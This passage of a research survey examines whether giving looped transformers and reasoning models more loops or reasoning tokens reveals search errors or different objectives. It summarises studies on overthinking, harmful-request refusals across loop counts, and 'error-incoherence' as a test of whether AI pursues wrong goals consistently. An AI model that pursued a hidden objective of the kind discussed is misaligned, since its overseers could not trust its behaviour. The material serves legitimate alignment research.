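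Timing matters in the other direction too, as changing an earlier step had no effect once the next position had settled on an answer. In networks trained on all positions, Zhou and colleagues replaced the vector at position 16 with one from another problem and looked at the next answer, at position 17. That answer followed the other problem in 94.6% of cases when they inserted the vector at loop 16, but never when they inserted it at loop 20. When they inserted it at loop 20 and also reset position 17 to its own loop-16 vector, the rate returned to 94.6%.

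If a network that searches for plans behaved in the same way and found a better first step during its extra loops, the later steps might already have settled and fail to adjust. The larger budget would then leave most of the old plan in place, whatever the network's objective.

### Training and design set the useful range

Varying the stopping point during training can also help a network keep its answers correct when it runs for longer. In another comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained one group of networks to stop after exactly four more loops than there were inputs, and another to stop after anywhere from zero to eight more. The average number of loops was the same. On 32-input problems, the varied group was slightly less accurate at loop 36, with 87.3% against 94.0%, but much more accurate at loop 64, with 85.6% against 30.0%.

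Training also determines how much of the computation each loop does. Zhou and colleagues trained other networks with twice as many loops as inputs. On 32-input problems, these networks were right 100% of the time at loop 64 but only 2.9% at loop 32, because they had spread the computation over more loops. Another network with the same design can complete the computation in 32 loops.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* that even repeating the same training can give different results. They trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60 digits. Training runs with similar accuracy on short numbers differed widely on long ones, even when the researchers took each answer from the loop that suited it best. This method would catch a correct answer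 that appeared even briefly at any loop they tried, so stopping at the wrong loop can't explain the difference.

Varying the number of loops by up to five in training made the runs more alike and their answers steadier as loops were added. Varying it by up to ten also kept results steady, but accuracy was lower than with five. Kuo and colleagues note that varying the stopping point can also stabilize a computation that fails on longer problems. A steady answer therefore doesn't necessarily come from a better computation.

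*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers on tasks that need several reasoning steps. More loops let the networks solve harder tasks than those in training, but too many loops lowered accuracy. The top answer's lead over the alternatives shrank more slowly in networks trained with varied loop counts.

Details of a network's design can also matter. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, trained small looped transformers with four loops. Some rescaled their internal numbers at the end of every loop and others did not. The two groups performed most alike at four loops, and the networks without rescaling did better with either fewer or more loops. A budget test could therefore give different results for two networks trained on the same task, even if they were about equally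 accurate at the number of loops used in training.

### Wrong answers after extra loops

One of Zhou and colleagues' last-position networks gives the right answer at loop 32 but usually a wrong one at loop 64, because it fails to keep a result it has already computed. A tester who didn't know how the network was trained might think the extra loops had revealed a different preference, since the readout scores the wrong answer highest at loop 64. That would be an objective error if those scores were the network's objective. But the weights are the same at both loops, training rewarded only correct answers, and the swap experiment shows that the network simulates the machine exactly.

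Reading the answer after every loop can separate a failure to keep it from a failure to compute it. If the answer appears and then disappears, the network didn't keep it. If it never appears, the network probably didn't compute it, unless it holds the answer in a form the readout can't translate. A failure to reuse an answer is harder to detect, because the answer can look correct at its own position while later steps go wrong. Finding this failure requires intervening inside the network, as the freezing and swapping experiments do.

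Training a network to keep its answers prevents overthinking but creates another problem for the budget test. The networks trained on one random position give nearly the same answers at loop 64 as at loop 32 because their training rewarded this. If such a network had reached a bad plan by loop 32, it might well output the same plan at loop 64 without searching any alternatives. The tester would then record an objective error, even though the extra loops had only preserved the earlier plan.

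One way to check whether extra loops do further work is to give the network a larger problem that needs them. The networks trained on one random position answered 85.9% of 64-input problems correctly at loop 64, so their later loops can carry out new steps when inputs remain to be processed. A wrong answer that persists through the extra loops is therefore more informative, but its cause is still uncertain. DT-Net also used its extra loops well on larger mazes, yet it failed on small ones whose starting square had several exits.

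## Language models run with repeated layers

Some language models loop like the maze networks, applying a block of layers several times before producing each token. The number of loops looks like an adjustable search budget, because anyone running the model can vary it without changing the weights.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers encode the text, a block of four layers runs r times, and two final layers give a probability for every possible next token. With 32 loops, the computation is 132 layers deep, although the model stores only eight. The block receives the encoded text again on every loop, as in the maze networks with recall.

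The Ouro models, described by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters. Unlike Huginn, they repeat all of their layers and don't feed the text in again. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained small Huginn-style and Ouro-style models on the same data. In the Huginn-style design, feeding the text back in raised accuracy on a varied set of reasoning problems from 48.3% to 54.9%, but lowered it on competition mathematics from 32.8% to 29.2%. Recall therefore helps language models less uniformly than it helped the maze networks.

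### Drawing the number of loops at random

Geiping and colleagues wanted Huginn to work at many depths, so they drew a new loop count at random for each batch of training text:

τ ~ Normal(log r̄ − σ²/2, σ)

r ~ Poisson(e^τ) + 1

They set r̄ to 32 and σ to ½. The first line samples a typical loop count, and the second samples the actual count around it, with a minimum of one loop. Most draws fall below the average of 33, but a long tail lies far above it, and the formulas imply that about one in twenty draws exceeds 64.

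The same weights therefore had to predict text after 20 loops, after 35 and occasionally after 70. Because Huginn was trained at all these depths, it is a better candidate for a budget test than a network trained at a single depth. But a single loop almost never comes up under this distribution, so a one-loop run is outside the trained range, and its mistakes are weak evidence of what a small budget does to a working search.

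On easy four-option science questions, Huginn answered 34.9% correctly with 1 loop, 57.2% with 4, 66.1% with 8, 68.4% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. The number of loops that help depends on the input. On a harder set, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but kept rising until about 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples.

Changing the number of loops can also have no effect. In an earlier attempt to train Huginn, the block learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, and the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. In a budget test on that model, adding loops would not correct any bad choices, because each loop repeated the work of the one before.

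### Past the trained number of loops

Ouro's models finished training at a fixed four loops, and Zhu and colleagues then ran them with one to eight. The table shows the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It also shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems for a version of the model trained further to write out its reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
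|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 67.6% | 68.6% | 52.0% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 75.6% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 76.4% | 64.7% |
| 6 | 73.8% | 69.2% | 56.3% |
| 8 | 72.2% | 39.3% | 39.0% |

The extra loops barely affect the multiple-choice score but halve the OlympiadBench score. One plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer depends on a single prediction, whereas a written solution is thousands of tokens long and an error in any of them can make it wrong.

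The trained range differs between the two models. Training began with eight loops, and Zhu and colleagues cut the number to four after 3 trillion tokens because training had become unstable. At that point they also made the larger model by copying the smaller model's 24 layers to get 48, so only the smaller model had run eight loops in training. Its reasoning version fell from 71.6% on OlympiadBench at four loops to 66.8% at eight, a much smaller loss than the larger model's. Early training with eight loops may have helped, although the two models declined about equally on MMLU.

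### Better answers are not evidence of search

A model's accuracy can rise with the number of loops even if the model does not search, because many problems need a long chain of steps but no comparison of alternatives. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, such as (a × b) + c, and give the remainder after division by 23. On expressions with 24 operations, a two-layer network that ran once got 7.5% right, while one that looped six times got 78.0%. The looped network had more steps in which to carry out the operations, but the task has no alternative plans to compare.

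Geiping and colleagues hope that looping lets a model explore several directions at once. Confirming this would take evidence from inside the model, like the competing routes in the Sokoban network's memory, rather than accuracy scores.

### What one loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, estimated how many separate blocks of layers a looped block can replace. They trained models with 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops and shortened the repeated block as the loops increased, so that every model applied 20 layers in total. To the results of 116 training runs they fitted

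L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

where L is the error in predicting unseen text, N₁ the number of parameters the model uses once, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants, and φ measures the worth of looping. If φ were 1, r loops would be as good as r separate blocks. If it were 0, they would be no better than one.

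The fitted value of φ is 0.46, so a block that runs four times is equivalent to 4^0.46, or about 1.9, separate blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. φ also depends on the training method. To save memory, Huginn learned only from the last eight loops of each run during training, and a shortcut of this kind lowered φ to 0.38.

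This law compares models that each run with the number of loops they were trained with, so it doesn't predict the effect of adding loops to a finished model. It also averages over all kinds of text, and loops can help more on reasoning problems. Using the same amount of computation, Huang and colleagues' looped model beat an ordinary model with four times as many stored parameters on a reading test and on school mathematics, though it did worse on several other tests.

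### Repeating layers in an ordinary model

Most language models have no loop. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried adding one at run time, without further training. Simply running a block of middle layers again usually made answers worse. A block g takes numbers x and adds an update F(x), so that g(x) = x + F(x). Running it K times adds K full updates, and the layers that follow receive numbers unlike those they received in training.

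Their remedy is to take K smaller steps:

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − 1/K) xₖ + (1/K) g(xₖ)

These steps add up to roughly one full update. The best version also mixes in the block's ordinary output. It raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score on a hard knowledge test by 2.64 percentage points, and most other gains were smaller. The choice of layers also matters. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, taking small steps through four middle layers raised the average over 16 tests by 0.55 points, while doing so through all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73 points.

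Neither method is suitable for testing the effect of a larger search budget. Plain repetition gives the later layers inputs outside the range they were trained on. The small steps avoid this because they are designed to end at the state the model would have reached anyway, so they refine the existing computation rather than extend it.

Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested whether added loops justify the extra compute. In the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, repeating 9 of the 36 layers raised the compute per token to 1.25 times the original. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics and from 76.0% to 76.6% on competition mathematics, and neither change was statistically significant. They also added loops to smaller and larger models during a short period of further training, and compared each with a copy trained on the same data without the loop.

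| Model size | Twin without loop | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4 billion | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9 billion | 86.5% | 85.9% |

Only the smallest model gained from looping, partly because it finished more of its answers. Small models often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A rule that cuts off the reasoning shortly before that limit raised the unlooped twin's score from 44% to 54% without extra computation. When both models had this rule, the looped one still led by 57.3% to 54.8%, even when Sukthanker and Cameron let the twin use the loop's extra computation for longer answers. A budget test without the rule would have counted many unfinished answers as search errors.

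### Comparing a shallow run with a deep one

With enough further training, an ordinary model can learn to use loops. In *Learning from Recurrence*, Chen, Elsdon and Goksen (2026) turned layers 8 to 11 of OLMo-2-1B, a 16-layer model, into a repeated block. They trained it on 50 billion tokens with random loop counts, chosen the same way as for Huginn, and gradually raised the average from 1 to 4. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the converted model solved 40.9% with one loop and 56.2% with four. A control model without loops, trained on the same data, solved 44.1%.

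To see what the extra loops change, they had the model write solutions with four loops and recorded its next-token probabilities after each loop. The top-ranked token was the same after all four loops at 95.6% of 715,596 positions. When the top choice did change, the final token was nearly always already among the top five after one loop. Solutions averaged about 96 tokens, so the top choice changed at about four positions per solution. A few such changes can decide whether a solution is correct, because every later token builds on them.

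These readings understate the difference between real one-loop and four-loop runs. Each reading taken after one loop could draw on earlier tokens that the model had chosen and processed with all four loops. In a real one-loop run, the model would also choose and process the earlier tokens with only one loop, and small differences could accumulate.

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen then trained the model on solutions it had written with four loops. The model wrote one solution to each of 50,000 problems, choosing the most probable token each time. They adjusted the repeated block so that the model became more likely to produce those solutions with a single loop. They kept wrong solutions and trained on the complete text, not only on the tokens where one loop and four loops gave different predictions. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with solutions the model had written with one loop.

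| Solutions used for training | GSM8K with one loop | GSM8K with four loops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 56.2% |
| Written with one loop | 38.1% | 59.3% |
| Written with four loops | 48.5% | 62.7% |

About half of the improvement at four loops appears even when the solutions come from one-loop runs, so that half doesn't depend on the deeper run's choices. The improvement at one loop does depend on those choices. As with MuZero, training has built some of the benefit of extra computation into the weights.

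Using the new block only in the first loop left accuracy at 56.3%, while using it only in loops two to four gave 62.5%. The update therefore didn't simply move the work of later loops into the first one.

### The same preferences or different ones

Chen, Elsdon and Goksen call the changes in ranking "preferences". The word refers to which token the model rates as more probable, and this can change without a change in the model's goal. If the model gets a multiplication wrong with one loop and right with four, it may be attempting the same calculation in both runs.

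Unlike a wider beam in machine translation, more loops change the scores a model gives to answers. Let P₁ and P₄ be the probabilities a model assigns with one loop and with four, and let y₁ and y₄ be the answers it writes at those depths. Ng's comparison would show whether y₄ is already more probable than y₁ under P₁. If so, the one-loop run made a search error in the text it wrote, because it chose one token at a time and missed the answer it scored higher. If y₁ is more probable under P₁ and y₄ is more probable under P₄, the extra loops have changed which answer scores higher. The comparison can't show whether the new scores reflect the same aim with more of the problem worked out, or a different aim.

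Random-depth training gives some reason to expect a model to have the same aim at every depth, since it rewards the model at each depth for predicting the same text. But the model's behavior at two depths could match on the training text and differ on unfamiliar requests, like the two goals in the red-door example.

Zhu and colleagues gave their Ouro models 330 harmful requests and had another language model rate the responses. Harmful responses became rarer as the number of loops increased, and the decline continued up to eight loops, where accuracy on other tasks was already falling. With more loops, the model might put more weight on refusing or get better at recognizing harmful requests. The second explanation has some support, because the model's internal states for harmful and harmless questions moved further apart with more loops, and most unsafe responses came from questions near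 the boundary between the two. Beyond four loops, the model may also be getting worse at writing a usable harmful answer. Checking whether it also refuses more harmless requests would help separate these explanations.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues asked a model whether pairs of questions meant the same thing. Its answers after two loops matched its answers after four on only 361 of 1,000 pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that later loops revise the answer. But two sets of random yes-or-no answers, each evenly split, would agree about half the time, so agreement as low as 36% suggests that the model shifted towards one of the two answers across the board rather than reconsidering each pair. After four loops the answers hardly changed, either because they had settled or because the model had never learned to do more with further loops.

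### Letting the model decide when to stop

Running every token through the same number of loops wastes computation. In *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, You, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an Ouro-style model with two loops and measured how much the second loop improved each prediction. The second loop made almost no difference for 52.3% of tokens and made the prediction worse for 21.7%.

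Learned halting lets the model set the number of loops for each token. In Ouro, a small extra output called a gate gives a probability λ of stopping after each loop. The model stops at the first loop n where

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ) ≥ q

or at the fourth loop if that comes first. The user sets the threshold q. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the left side comes to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84. With q at 0.5 the model stops after two loops, and with q at 0.8 after three.

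Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they rewarded it for spreading its choices across depths, because otherwise it drifted towards always using the last loop. In the second, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only when another loop would noticeably improve the next-token prediction. With 2.5 loops on average, the smaller model scored about 66% on MMLU, close to the 67% it reached with four.

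Huginn can stop early without any such training. Geiping and colleagues end the loop when the token probabilities barely change from one loop to the next. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics questions. The rule measures only how soon the output settles, and a wrong answer can settle quickly, so the extra loops don't show careful moral deliberation.

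You et al. went further and trained the gate together with the rest of the model, which they call TaH2. They trained a separate model for each maximum number of loops, starting each time from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy over ten tests.

| Maximum loops | Ouro-style, always uses the maximum | TaH2 | TaH2's computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.3% | 40.6% | 1.21 times |
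| 4 | 36.4% | 40.9% | 1.47 times |
| 8 | not reported | 42.5% | 2.37 times |

An ordinary model with the same training scored 37.7%, and the last column gives each model's compute relative to that one. The gate accounts for only part of TaH2's lead, since a version without it still scored 39.4% with two loops and 40.3% with four. Each row is a model with its own weights, so the rise from 40.6% to 42.5% doesn't show how the first model would score if allowed eight loops.

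With learned halting, the budget is an output of the network, like the Sokoban network's pacing. An experimenter can raise the threshold or the maximum, but the gate determines which tokens get more loops, using the same internal state that produces the answer. TaH2 also combines the predictions from all the loops it runs, weighting them by the gate's probabilities, so the gate affects the scoring as well as the stopping point.

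Suppose a model with a gate that decides when to stop looping makes a bad choice after one loop, and raising the maximum number of loops from two to eight doesn't change the choice. If the gate still stopped the model after one loop, the model did no extra computation, so the test isn't evidence about the model's objective. The experimenter has to record how many loops the model ran at the tokens that decided the answer. Forcing the model to continue would add the missing computation, but if it was trained to stop at that point, the later loops would run under conditions they weren't trained for.

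## Reasoning models: the length they choose and the length imposed on them

A looped model does its extra work inside the network before each token appears, whereas a reasoning model does much of its work in text that it writes before answering. Developers train models to reason this way mostly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. The number of reasoning tokens is an obvious candidate for a search budget because it is easy to count and fairly easy to change. But the model's own output normally determines when the reasoning stops. A tester can either record that length or impose a different one, and the two kinds of experiment suggest different conclusions.

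### What one more token adds

A transformer runs its layers once for each token it writes. The token then joins the text, and every later pass can read it. One more token of reasoning therefore adds both a pass through the network and a new piece of input.

Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a number the network works out in layer 30 can't return to layer 5. Once the model has written the number down, though, the next pass receives it at the first layer and can build on it. A 40-layer model that answers at once has 40 layers of sequential computation, but if it writes 1,000 tokens first, it has up to 40,000.

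Written reasoning helps most when a problem needs many steps in sequence. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared immediate answers with written reasoning in three fairly small, older models. With reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 23.1% to 91.1% on school mathematics, but only from 74.1% to 78.7% on the general knowledge test MMLU. Immediate answers became less accurate as problems needed more sequential steps, while answers with reasoning stayed about equally accurate. On a programming test, reasoning lowered the same model's score from 74.4% to 45.7%, though it raised the score of a larger Qwen model from 62.2% to 85.4%.

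Written reasoning also changes how the model scores its answers. Let x be the input, z the reasoning so far and y a possible answer. A translation network scores y by log P(y|x) at every beam width, whereas a reasoning model scores it by log P(y|x, z), and z changes with every reasoning token. If z contains the line "7 × 8 = 54", the model may give its highest score to an answer that would have scored low without that line. A longer run therefore breaks the first condition of the budget test, that the scoring stays the same while the search grows.

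### Filler tokens as a control

To see what the extra passes do without new information, researchers replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers 1, 2, 3... The filler is the same for every question, so it gives no information about the problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that transformers can benefit from filler after being trained specifically to use it. Some large models now benefit without such training.

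In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 by putting filler between the question and the answer and allowing no written reasoning.

| Task | Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27.3% | 35.6% |
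| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because a token can only draw on text that precedes it.

The researchers also read the network's internal numbers at the dots. One question was the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, or 74 + 6. On questions of this kind, the first fact tends to appear early in the filler and the second later, and the sum forms in the last layers just before the answer. When the model gets the sum wrong, both facts are usually still there but the sum is missing. To test whether the answer depends on the numbers at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one system of equations into another. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% it became the answer to the other problem.

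Filler still does less than written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate result formed just before the model wrote it. With dots, the results formed in the same order of layers as in an immediate answer, but were spread over more positions. Theory predicts this kind of difference, because the dots are known in advance, so the network can process them all at once, and nothing from the top layer returns to the bottom. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) says that filler makes the computation wider and written reasoning makes it deeper. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a precise version for idealised transformers. With a fixed number of layers and enough filler, they can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰, which parallel computation can handle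 in a fixed number of stages. Written reasoning also lets them solve sequential problems that most theorists believe lie outside that class. In a search, filler might help a model consider more options side by side, but it wouldn't let the model follow a much longer line of moves.

Adding filler also changes more than the amount of computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tried 17 kinds of filler and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the gains depended on the filler, the task and the model. When Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers, the fillers that hurt most in a prompt without worked examples helped most in a prompt with five or ten. In the newer Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, apparently because the model stopped giving short answers.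 In one test, the gain remained even when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question, so it can't have come from computation on the question at those tokens. Baherwani and colleagues note that inserted tokens also shift positions and attention, and they don't attribute the gains to extra computation alone. The copying experiment by Brauer and colleagues is stronger evidence that the model does useful computation at the dots, but only for the tasks they tested.

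### Ways of imposing a length

The simplest way to change the length of the reasoning is to ask the model for more or less of it. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) varied the instructions to obtain different average lengths. On the hardest competition problems, accuracy could fall as the reasoning grew. But an instruction may change the method as well as the length. For example, a model told to reason thoroughly might split a problem into cases it would otherwise handle together.

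Companies that sell access to models often provide a setting for the reasoning budget. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used low, medium and high settings for OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and budgets from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The companies had not published how these settings work. If a setting is only an upper limit, raising it may change nothing, as with the looped models that decide when to stop.

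Forced continuation gives the tester more control. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with their model s1, and *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method. When the model is about to finish too early, a program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the budget runs out, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer. This sets the length almost exactly, but "Wait" also suggests that something is wrong with the reasoning so far.

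Aggarwal and Welleck trained their 2025 model L1 on prompts that each stated a target number of tokens. The reward depended on both a correct answer and how closely the reasoning matched the target length. Like the random loop counts in Huginn's training, this brings many budgets into the trained range, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the same procedure at each one. The model could learn to check its work when the target is 3,000 tokens and skip the check when it is 500, in which case changing the target would change the method as well as the budget.

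### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They run a model many times on the same question and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results differ between runs. The paper uses "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

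For coding tasks, the results are passes and failures on unit tests, which are small programs that each check one thing about the code. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. If a model passes a test in a fraction p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). With 30 runs:

| Passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
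| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test, variance's share of the error equals the pass rate, so it can rise while the model improves. For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error. On multiple-choice questions, they use the probabilities of the answer options instead of passes and failures. Two other ways of measuring the error gave similar results.

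The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all 2025 models since overtaken by newer ones. The tasks were GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU; SWE-bench, where a model repairs real software; and questions about AI safety, including self-preservation. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts used ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples per set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the examples.

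### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by the average length of the models' reasoning and found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. This held for every model and kind of task they measured. But models reason longer and make more mistakes on harder questions, and critics object that difficulty alone may explain the trend. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty.

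To remove the effect of difficulty, they divided the samples for each GPQA question at the median length. The longer half had a substantially larger share of variance, although its accuracy was about the same. Dividing SWE-bench runs by the number of actions gave a similar result. An invented example with two tasks shows how accuracy can stay level while the share changes:

| Runs | Pass rate on task 1 | Pass rate on task 2 | Average | Variance's share |
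|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Longer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Here the shorter runs always give the same result on a task, whether right or wrong, and the longer ones vary.

Another objection is that, even on a single question, longer runs may disagree more because of the question, whatever model is answering it. A short argument may be able to make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one could support any of them. The split at the median therefore shows that longer runs are less consistent, but not that their length is the cause.

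Other studies suggest that causation often runs the other way, and that trouble early in a run makes it long. *Re²* (2026) drew 128 answers to each problem and found that the longer answers to a problem were less accurate. It explains this by poor starts, which lead to long answers and from which models seldom recover. To test this, the study cut the reasoning off at different points and had the model finish it several times. The later the cut, the more often accuracy fell sharply below that of a fresh start. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared answers that followed the same plan and differed only in how many words they used. In one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252 in ordinary samples but about zero in these.

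Long reasoning is also a stronger sign of a wrong answer in some models than in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to the same 500 mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 44.4% of the time in its longest tenth of answers, compared with 93.3% at its best length. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was right 84.4% of the time in its longest tenth, a few points below its peak. The link between length and accuracy also depends on how often the model solves the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that length made little difference on questions a model almost always or almost never solved. On questions it solved some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers.

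### Why imposed budgets give a different result

When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget on GPQA, accuracy improved, and variance made up a slightly smaller share of the error for every model except Sonnet 4. Most models' errors therefore became slightly more consistent with a larger budget, whereas errors were less consistent when the model itself chose to reason for longer.

The results are compatible because one comes from sorting runs by the length the model chose and the other from changing the budget for every run. Suppose that a model solves a problem without difficulty in some runs and stops after 2,000 tokens. In other runs it reaches a contradiction, tries several repairs and stops after 6,000. The long runs end in more varied answers, but the contradiction caused both the variety and the length, so stopping these runs at 2,000 tokens wouldn't make their answers agree.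 Sorting by chosen length puts the runs with a contradiction in one group. A larger budget lets every run continue for longer, and the model may then find its mistake in some of those runs.

Hägele and colleagues also think better error correction probably explains the improvement, with an effect similar to averaging over samples. They couldn't confirm this because the companies' methods are private. In Qwen3, whose reasoning they could read, they counted uses of the word "Wait" as a rough sign of self-correction. On GPQA, the word's frequency had no clear relation to variance's share of the error. On MMLU, variance's share was larger when the word appeared more often, the opposite of what successful correction would produce. But the count is weak evidence either way, because a model may also write "Wait" more often when its reasoning is already going wrong.

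To test the effect of the search budget, the experimenter has to set the reasoning length rather than let the model choose it. Suppose a model chooses badly in short runs and well in long ones. The longer search may have found the better option, or an early observation in the reasoning may have led both to the good choice and to more writing. Assigning the length at random would separate these explanations, provided the method of imposing it doesn't itself favour one choice.

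### What "incoherence" means

Much of the criticism concerns the word "incoherence". In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent works against itself or has no stable aim. The paper's measure is only the share of the error that varies between runs. A program that prints the same wrong answer to every question therefore has an error-incoherence of zero, while a system that hardly ever fails can score close to 100%, as the third row of the unit-test table suggests. Critics also point out that playing some games well requires randomness. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player, for example, has to vary its moves as part of a coherent strategy.

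The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion. One suggested describing the measure as the consistency of errors across samples, and the revised paper and blog post use the narrower term "error-incoherence". In a longer reply to critics, an author defended the link to goals, arguing that a system that reliably pursues the wrong goal would show bias, and that if variance dominates, a system's bad behaviour is less likely to stay consistent between runs or over time. This is reasonable for errors that the tests can detect, but a goal that doesn't affect a model's answers to science questions adds neither bias nor variance to its score on them.

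The measure also doesn't separate search errors from objective errors. Hägele and colleagues describe failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a search that always fails in the same way also counts as bias. The Sokoban network, for example, failed on large zig-zag levels because its paths faded too soon. Greedy translation gives the same output on every run, so all its mistakes would count as bias, including those that a wider beam would correct. Variance doesn't prove a search error either, since a model that scores two options almost equally may switch between them however long it reasons. High bias is therefore a reason to check whether the model has a different objective, but it isn't enough to show that it does.

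### Networks that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also built an experiment in which the correct objective is known. They used the function

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

which has the shape of a bowl in four dimensions, with its lowest point at b. The matrix A makes the bowl 50 times more curved in one direction than in another. A conventional program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points in steps of fixed length. The researchers then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position, writing the numbers as digits.

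In the test, each network followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. It always chose the most probable digit, so a second run from the same point would follow the same path. The variance therefore seems to measure how end points differ between starting points, rather than between repeated attempts at one problem. The bias measures how far the average end point is from b.

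Larger networks finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They present this as evidence about whether more capable systems will tend to pursue the wrong goal effectively or the right goal unreliably.

A critic replied that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a preference for some other point. This objection is strong because training rewarded the networks only for copying steps, and a small mistake in the same direction at each step would shift the average end point even if the network had no wrong target. The experiment also doesn't establish that a network represents b as a goal. An author responded by questioning the distinction between ability and preference, and argued that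 trends measured in small systems are a better guide than thought experiments because they have often held in much larger systems. The trend may well continue in larger networks, but that wouldn't show that the bias comes from a wrong goal.

The results for real language models were less uniform. In the Qwen3 family, variance's share fell as the models got larger on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the measurements were noisy.

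### Abandoning a correct answer

In a 2026 paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Zhou and colleagues studied overthinking in written reasoning. They used forced continuation to run two models with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek's R1-32B and Muennighoff and colleagues' s1-32B, at budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

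| Budget in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

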